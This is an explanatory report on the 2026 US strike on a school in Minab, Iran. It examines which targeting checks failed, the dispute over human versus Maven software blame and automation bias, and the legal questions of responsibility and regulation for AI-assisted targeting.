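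The UN mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the 18-page report is not binding. The mission could judge what was publicly knowable about the school but, as far as published accounts indicate, did not have the Pentagon's internal records.

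In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until at least after the 3 November elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but that period would not begin while the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing, as it still did in October. The report does not appear to have been released by early December. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), which assessed the strike's legality in November, had to rely on evidence available to outsiders.

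### Which checks could have caught the error

Vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, was the check best suited to finding this mistake. It is optional in American procedure, although a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked for vetting. Earlier reviews had left the entry unchanged. Vetting would have found the mistake only with a recent image or a source outside MIDB, because an image as old as the entry would have matched it.

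The analyst's note could have prevented the strike if a target developer had read it. The analyst noticed the change, but nobody copied the remark into MIDB. It is not known whether anyone had a duty to do so. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns, and what happens to a target after they do (Kaine 2026).

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated information, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* quotes the wording that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The bypassing is the most damaging claim about the commanders, and it could be checked against the Pentagon's logs. Public accounts do not establish how many targets carried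 the alert or whether the alert for Minab contained anything besides a date.

The number of targets with old intelligence matters because an alert about age doesn't identify which entries are wrong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 targets had old intelligence and five of those were no longer military. A commander would see 800 identical warnings, nearly all of them on valid targets, and might start to ignore them. But at half an hour per target, 20 analysts could check all 800 in two ten-hour days. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the imagery agency NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. A thorough check might take longer, but even a short one could have found the school's playground and website.

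The no-strike list could have prevented the attack only if it included the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to his office had halted work to update it. An American official said target developers did not know the building was a school. This suggests the school was missing from the list, though nobody has publicly confirmed that.

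A collateral damage estimate was unlikely to reveal the error, because an analyst who believed the building was naval would not have counted the children. The estimation procedure could still have helped, since its 2015 edition required an analyst without a recent image to warn the commander. It is not known whether anyone gave that warning here, or whether the newer edition contains the same rule.

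*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) cites former officials who said that military lawyers scrutinise the standing target list. The lawyers would have removed a site identified as a school. But a lawyer who reads "IRGC naval facility" has no legal grounds to object unless the file also shows how old the evidence is and the lawyer asks about it. Nobody has described what the lawyers saw in this case.

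A review by Central Command's civilian-harm team would have mapped the civilian surroundings and might have identified the school. Such reviews were routine in recent years but not mandatory. According to Bloomberg's sources, no one on the team looked at the site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning.

The last opportunity to catch the error came shortly before launch. Albergotti's sources say that people normally review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. That comparison could well have shown the new walls, but a person has to notice something odd before the software is used, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. After launch there was no crew watching the target who might have seen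 a playground, as there would have been with a manned aircraft or a drone.

Many people could have stopped this attack, but their number gives a false sense of safety. Suppose six reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of recognising the school. If they work from separate evidence, the chance that at least one recognises it is 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶). If all six rely on the same entry and the same old image, they will tend to miss it together, and the chance may be barely above 30 per cent. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage. Each approval may have reassured the next reviewer without adding any evidence.

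### Whether people or software were to blame

Accounts of the cause differ. Former officials told Semafor in March that people were to blame, because analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them in the database. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the data that goes into the software or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing has shown its software to be at fault.

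These accounts are mostly compatible because they cover different issues. Semafor's sources explain how the error got into the database, Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it later, and Palantir's statement concerns who was responsible for the data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for what goes into Maven, but that users of such tools often expect something different from what the contract says. Staff could have relied on Maven for a function it did not have, even if it worked as designed.

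That would be a clear case of automation bias, but it is unclear how many staff held this belief, and Bloomberg's sources could not explain where it came from. Palantir employees, some of them former senior officers, worked at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. Palantir's position would be weaker if they or the training material had encouraged the belief. If the staff had simply assumed it, the command's training would be the more obvious failure.

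The staff's expectation is harder to reconcile with CNN's report. If the target-development platform did warn that the intelligence was old, the staff were right to expect a warning from software, and the problem was that commanders ignored it. The alerts may have appeared in one program but not carried over to Maven, where other staff took the absence of alerts to mean that the data was current. Or everyone may have seen the alerts, and the command may find it more comfortable to blame overreliance on Maven than to admit that senior officers bypassed the warnings. The available accounts do not make clear whether the platform with the alerts was Maven, a part of it or a separate system.

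The claims also come from different stages of the inquiry. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined AI models and other programs and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Bloomberg's September account lists overreliance on AI among the contributing factors. Investigators may have changed their view after interviewing the staff. The two claims may also be about different things, since software that doesn't produce an error can still make people less likely to look for one.

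Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. An automated comparison with a public map might well have helped. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovene account of Bloomberg's investigation, notes that the school was on Google Maps. But the error passed through AI-enabled software that Central Command already had, and such software can find a school only if someone has set it up to look for one.

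Palantir has since added such a function, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for facts that would disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. No published test shows how many real errors it finds or how many false alarms it raises. It can't check an entry against an analyst's note in a tool it has no access to. Commanders who bypassed earlier warnings to save time could also bypass these.

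### One known error among 1,000 targets

The Minab strike alone is not enough to estimate how often American forces misidentify targets. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so if this was the only mistake, the rate that day was about one in 1,000. Even then, a single mistake is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from roughly one in 40,000 to one in 180. Other mistakes may also never have come to light, because a strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed as a barracks is less likely to be investigated than one that kills more than 100 children.

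The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. Cooper said that 38 of these 39 cases, all except Minab, had no connection to an American munition, according to Airwars (2026). If true, this is reassuring about schools and hospitals, but it doesn't cover homes or workshops, and outsiders can't check it without the strike records.

The case also cannot show whether a slower process without Maven would have spared the school. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Targeting in that war was much slower and did not use Maven. In the Minab case, too, unhurried reviews over several years had failed to correct the entry.

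More time might still have led commanders to act on the alerts. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to justify for planned targets in a war a country starts by choice than when it is responding to an attack. Analysts had not updated all the old intelligence when the strikes began. A few more days would have let them update more of it, though perhaps not the entry for Minab.

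Speed may also have increased the number of deaths, apart from the mistake itself. Iran closed its schools within half an hour of the first strikes. If the same wrong entry had led to a strike two days later, the school would probably have been empty.

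## Who is responsible for a recommended strike

Accounts of the Minab strike blame analysts, commanders and the staff who relied on Maven. The law of armed conflict imposes duties on several of these people at once, and none on the software. But breaching those duties is not always a crime, so a strike can be unlawful even when no court could convict anyone for it.

### What the law requires before an attack

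Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists these duties most fully. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

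The phrase "plan or decide" covers more people than the engagement authority. In the example of the launcher at the farm, the target developer who wrote the file had a duty to verify it. The officer who approves the attack has a separate duty, and may rely on the developer's work only if there is good reason to think the developer checked it.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also applies to the people who carry it out. A drone operator who sees children get off a bus at the farm must stop the attack, even though the order is valid. Software can help by monitoring the site until the last moment, but if it stops collecting images once an officer has approved the attack, nobody will learn about the bus.

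"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. A four-minute call to an observer is feasible for an attack planned days ahead, but perhaps not for a unit under fire. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that creates its own time pressure can't use it as an excuse.

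The American position puts more weight on speed. When the Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, revised its Law of War Manual in 2023, it affirmed that commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains that, under the new text, these decisions must also be consistent with the duty to take feasible precautions. The two positions probably agree about a unit under fire, but are more likely to conflict over a planned assault such as the one on Iran, where the attacker chose both the date and the number of targets.

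### Which states the rules bind

In *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, Schmitt (2024) and military lawyers from four countries set out the law of targeting. Additional Protocol I had 174 parties at the time. Ukraine and Russia are parties, but the United States and Israel are not, and neither is Iran, according to the legal journal JUSTICE.

States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they consider them binding. Customary law includes the treaty's duties to verify targets, take feasible precautions and cancel an attack on a protected place. The United States disputes some details of how others describe these rules, but accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

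One such dispute concerned targets that might be civilian. The Protocol requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a person, or an object normally in civilian use, is civilian. Until 2023, the American manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Under the current version, commanders should presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the update also added a section on verifying targets. Another Lieber Institute article questioned whether the new presumption was prudent, both as legal policy and for fighting wars.

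The presumption gives limited protection against a bad database. If an entry lists a school as a naval building, the entry indicates a military objective, so an officer who trusts it has no doubt to resolve. The duty to verify is more useful because it requires the officer to check the entry even when nothing looks wrong.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a targeting decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done, which Dorsey describes as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. The test excludes hindsight. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the needless destruction of northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him.

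A commander's honest belief is not always a defence. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander may therefore be wrong without breaking the law, but can't avoid responsibility by refusing to look at available evidence.

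Whether it is reasonable to follow a system that is usually right depends partly on what a check would cost. Suppose that 95 of every 100 nominations are correct, and that a ten-minute check catches 80 per cent of the errors. Checking 1,000 nominations takes about 167 hours and finds 40 of the 50 errors. That is a little over four hours of work for each mistaken attack it prevents:

time per mistake prevented = time per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

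If the system were right 999 times in 1,000, the same check would take about 208 hours per mistake prevented. No legal text contains this formula, but it helps explain why knowing that a system is usually right isn't enough to decide whether to check its recommendations. Four hours is a short time to spend to avoid bombing the wrong house. An army might reasonably decline to spend 208 hours on vehicles in an empty desert but still spend them on buildings in a town, where one mistake could kill dozens of people.

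The officer also has to know what the 95 per cent refers to. An average over all nominations is a poor guide to this one if the system performs far worse in snow or with old database entries. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (2025) argues that decision-makers need to understand how intelligence analysis works in order to comply with the law. An officer who can't tell a tested error rate from a supplier's claim will struggle to judge whether relying on the figure is reasonable.

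The ICRC recommends that no one use a system's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and that users check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. This follows closely from the duty to verify, although the ICRC's recommendations do not have the force of a treaty. The ICRC also suggests "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought.

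Ignoring a system can also be unreasonable, especially when it warns of civilians. A warning can be useful at a lower accuracy than a target nomination, because it only has to raise a doubt, whereas a nomination has to justify using force. Suppose software flags a house as occupied, and such warnings are right only 30 per cent of the time. A nomination with that accuracy would be a very weak basis for an attack, but a 30 per cent chance that a family is at home is a good reason to look again if looking is feasible.

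An officer who ignores a nomination may lose a military opportunity but normally breaks no rule of targeting, because the law permits attacks on military objectives without requiring them. The law is less clear on whether a commander must use advisory software at all. If a headquarters already had a tested tool that reliably found civilians whom the staff missed, leaving it off could be a failure to take a feasible precaution. That argument would be much weaker if nobody had tested the tool in similar conditions.

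Widespread use of such systems could also change what people consider reasonable. If every officer in a headquarters approves targets in 20 seconds, that may start to look normal. The law compares an officer with a competent commander, not an average one, but courts and investigators learn about competent practice mostly from officers. Human Rights Watch warns that the standard of civilian protection could drift downwards in this way. Dorsey is concerned that commanders may lose their skills, which would make this worse because fewer officers would know what a careful review can find.

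### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" for harm that learning machines cause, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. For advisory software, it goes like this:

1. People are to blame for a wrongful death only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it.
2. An officer who approves a proposal that nobody can examine has neither knowledge nor control.
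3. The developers and database keepers did not decide to attack.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame.

Blanchard and Bruun describe two practical problems that make the argument plausible. The "black box" problem is that people can't explain why a system produced an output, and the "many hands" problem is that the result depends on decisions by many people over the system's life. Both can arise earlier in the targeting cycle with advisory software than with autonomous weapons, so an investigator may have to trace a mistake through several offices.

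### Carelessness and war crimes

People can be to blame for harm they did not foresee if they would have foreseen it by taking reasonable care. A driver who hits a child while reading a text message didn't know the child was there, but should have been watching the road. An officer who approves the attack on the farm without opening the available drone video is in a similar position.

Defenders of the argument can reply that this kind of blame rarely supports a conviction for a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally. Its crimes require intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise. An officer who sincerely mistakes a school for a barracks does not intend to attack civilians, however careless the mistake. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that recklessness (consciously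 taking an unjustified risk) was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but not negligence.

The UN mission's finding that the American failure at Minab "went beyond negligence" therefore matters, but a trial would be hard to arrange. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so it could hear the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the matter.

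The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows how the law can treat a mistaken strike. A gunship destroyed the hospital, which was run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The coordinates had led the crew to an empty field, so they chose a nearby building that seemed to match their target's description. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list available. The military found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It did not call the attack a war crime, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

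Military law can go further than international criminal law. American military law, for example, punishes even negligent dereliction of duty. When such cases go unpunished, it is therefore often because the army chose not to punish them, even though it could have.

Software adds a harder case, because its error rate can be known in advance. Suppose a commander lets staff attack 200 people from a list on which 10 per cent of the names are wrong. The commander can say that each target was probably a militant. But about 20 of the 200 will be civilians, and if the errors are independent, the chance that none will be is less than one in a billion. The commander doesn't know which attacks are mistakes but is practically certain that some are.

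The law is unsettled on whether a commander commits a war crime by attacking from a list while knowing that some of the targets on it are misidentified. Courts usually examine one attack at a time, which favours the commander. A prosecutor could reply that the commander made a single decision to attack from the list without checking it, and knew that some strikes would hit the wrong people. Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent would raise this question if the officers' accounts are accurate.

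### Officers who cannot refuse and commanders who set the pace

An officer who can't examine a proposal may still be able to reject it. An officer who knowingly approves a proposal they can't check has chosen to act in ignorance, and may be to blame for that choice. This argument works well for an experienced officer with time and authority, but less well for a lieutenant who has 72 seconds per target and whose superiors reverse every refusal. If those conditions prevent the lieutenant from making a real decision, more of the blame belongs to whoever created them.

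Under the Rome Statute's doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, so the doctrine seems well suited to a commander who never asks how the staff reviews targets.

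Command responsibility applies only if someone under the commander's control committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and if every officer honestly believed the system's output, there may be no crime for the commander to be responsible for. The doctrine is therefore weakest in the case that best supports the responsibility-gap argument, where everyone in a headquarters is honest but relies on the same wrong entry.

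Even if this doctrine does not apply, the commander may be responsible for their own acts. Someone who orders staff to skip a feasible check is among those who "plan or decide", and has broken the duty to take precautions. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders bypassed the alerts before Minab, investigators could start with that decision, regardless of what the officer at the end of the process saw.

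### Developers and database keepers

People can be blamed for contributing to an attack even if they did not decide on it. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the wrong target data, though none of them had ordered the strike. An analyst who sees that a naval building has become a school and tells nobody may also be at fault, as may a developer who hides a known weakness of a detector.

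The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a strike, it is harder to show that any one person's contribution was bad enough to make them responsible. If nobody had the job of copying notes like the one about Minab into the target database, no individual neglected it, and the fault lies with those who organised the work. An army can prevent much of this problem by naming the person responsible for each entry and logging who changed or reviewed it.

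Suppliers have more protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain lawsuits over design defects. This protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A software company that updates its product every few weeks might struggle to meet the first condition, but even then, foreign victims would face many other obstacles in an American court.

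### State responsibility without a guilty individual

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. To argue that the United States owes compensation, the families in Minab would have to show that American forces broke a rule, for instance by failing to take a feasible precaution, but they would not have to identify the careless officer. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million for the dead and injured, although no one had faced a criminal trial.

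Defenders of the argument can reply that a payment from the treasury does not assign blame and may not deter the people who make the next decision. Victims also depend on their own government to pursue the claim, and powerful states often refuse to accept liability.

State responsibility does not cover civilian harm caused by a lawful attack. If the enemy disguised a civilian lorry as a launcher to draw fire, an attack on it may have been lawful as long as everyone took reasonable care. The driver's family would then have no claim to reparation under the law of armed conflict. Such cases predate AI, since armies have always made reasonable mistakes. To cover such harm, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2022, which would make states pay for both lawful and unlawful acts that injure civilians. States have not adopted the idea.

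The argument therefore fails as a general claim that nobody is to blame. It is stronger as a warning that it is hard to convict anyone under criminal law when many people each make a small, honest mistake. Advisory software can make such cases more common by misleading more people in the same way.

### Whether weapons reviews cover advisory software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty but reviews new weapons under its own rules. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether advisory software does, and say states have yet to address the question systematically.

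The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon is part of a "means" of warfare, and that software influencing how forces use weapons is part of a "method". On this reading, Maven needs a review because it recommends which weapon to use against which target. One objection is that almost everything in a headquarters influences how forces use weapons, including maps and chat programs. The ICRC partly answers this by saying that reviewing other systems that inform decisions to use force is at least good practice, though not always a legal duty.

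A review would also need to look at the people who use the software. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider automation bias and to repeat the review whenever a change to the system alters its function or effects. Replacing Claude with another language model or retraining a detector could be such a change. If Maven's developers still work in 90-day cycles, reviewers might have to repeat the review four times a year.

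The useful result of such a review would be a list of conditions, such as "not in snow" or "only with an image from the past 90 days". A pass alone would mean little, because a careful staff could use nearly any advisory system lawfully. Someone would then have to make sure that officers know the conditions and the software enforces them.

### American rules

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, as far as public records show. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, for many autonomous weapons, approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

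The directive can cover software that points out targets to an operator if the software is part of a weapon system. It barely addresses a separate platform that recommends a target for an ordinary aircraft with an ordinary bomb. It therefore sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, no maximum age for a database entry and no rule on independent evidence, leaving these to targeting doctrine and local procedures.

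Even the definition of an autonomous weapon is in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definition rather than starting again. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 reportedly gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy, so the 2023 version may no longer be in force.

The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revision predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Of the four roles, the officer's would become that of supervisor. The document says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines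 but does not supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may be true of present practice, since the doctrine describes a possible future. But the official's statement will be hard to reconcile with the doctrine if the armed forces build what it describes.

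The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also favours speed. It calls for deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release, which would leave little time for the repeated reviews that the ICRC wants. It also calls for contracts that allow any lawful use. One of its leading projects is a network of AI agents for decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

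Congress has mostly asked for information and testing. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers of Directive 3000.09 and to set up a team to develop common standards for assessing AI models. These standards could apply to advisory software, which the directive largely does not cover.

The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Its rule on killing would probably not have affected the strike on Minab, because people authorised that attack.

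### International talks

No international forum deals specifically with advisory software. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but its mandate covers only those weapons.

Broader initiatives cover advisory software, but only in general terms. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It asks states to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague the same year and have produced similar documents. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

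In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI as a whole, and a later resolution, 80/58, scheduled informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. The exchanges included groups outside government but were not treaty negotiations.

Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. It also wants states to disclose the role AI plays in their use of force. It criticises the existing declarations for describing "responsibility" so abstractly that they may obscure duties states already have.

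Much would depend on how the words "as the basis" are interpreted. An army could claim that its analysts' judgement is the basis and the software only an aid, as Israel already says of Lavender. A stricter reading would stop most current uses of Maven for targeting, and perhaps also tools that help find civilians. The states that rely most on such systems have little reason to accept it. Disclosure is a smaller demand, and even figures on how often officers reject nominations would help outsiders judge whether a moratorium is necessary.

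### SIPRI's three options

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states, one of which is to add advisory software to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade discussing human control and the risks to civilians, so states could build on that work and would not have to pay for another forum. Combined talks would also suit equipment such as the Patriot, which can be classed as either advisory software or an autonomous weapon.

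However, those talks deliberately avoid focusing on any one technology, so they could miss problems specific to AI and its data. They would also have to either cover only the software closest to a weapon or take on so many uses that the discussion becomes shallow. A narrow scope might exclude a case like Minab, because people approved the strike and the original error was in a database.

Separate talks on advisory software could address such errors directly. They could draw on rules for AI in health care and policing, and examine the surveillance that feeds targeting systems, which raises questions of human rights as well as the law of war. But states would need years to agree on the scope of the talks and build expertise. Two sets of talks might also produce conflicting rules for the same equipment.

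States could also decide not to single out advisory software, and leave it to general discussions of military AI. This is the most flexible choice, and it avoids arguments over which category a system belongs to. But it would probably produce broad principles with few detailed safeguards.

Blanchard and Bruun think that the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these choices, and that the outcome will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The case for one is strongest if the main dangers come from old data, hurried reviews and misplaced trust, since talks about autonomous weapons are unlikely to produce a rule on how often someone must check a database.
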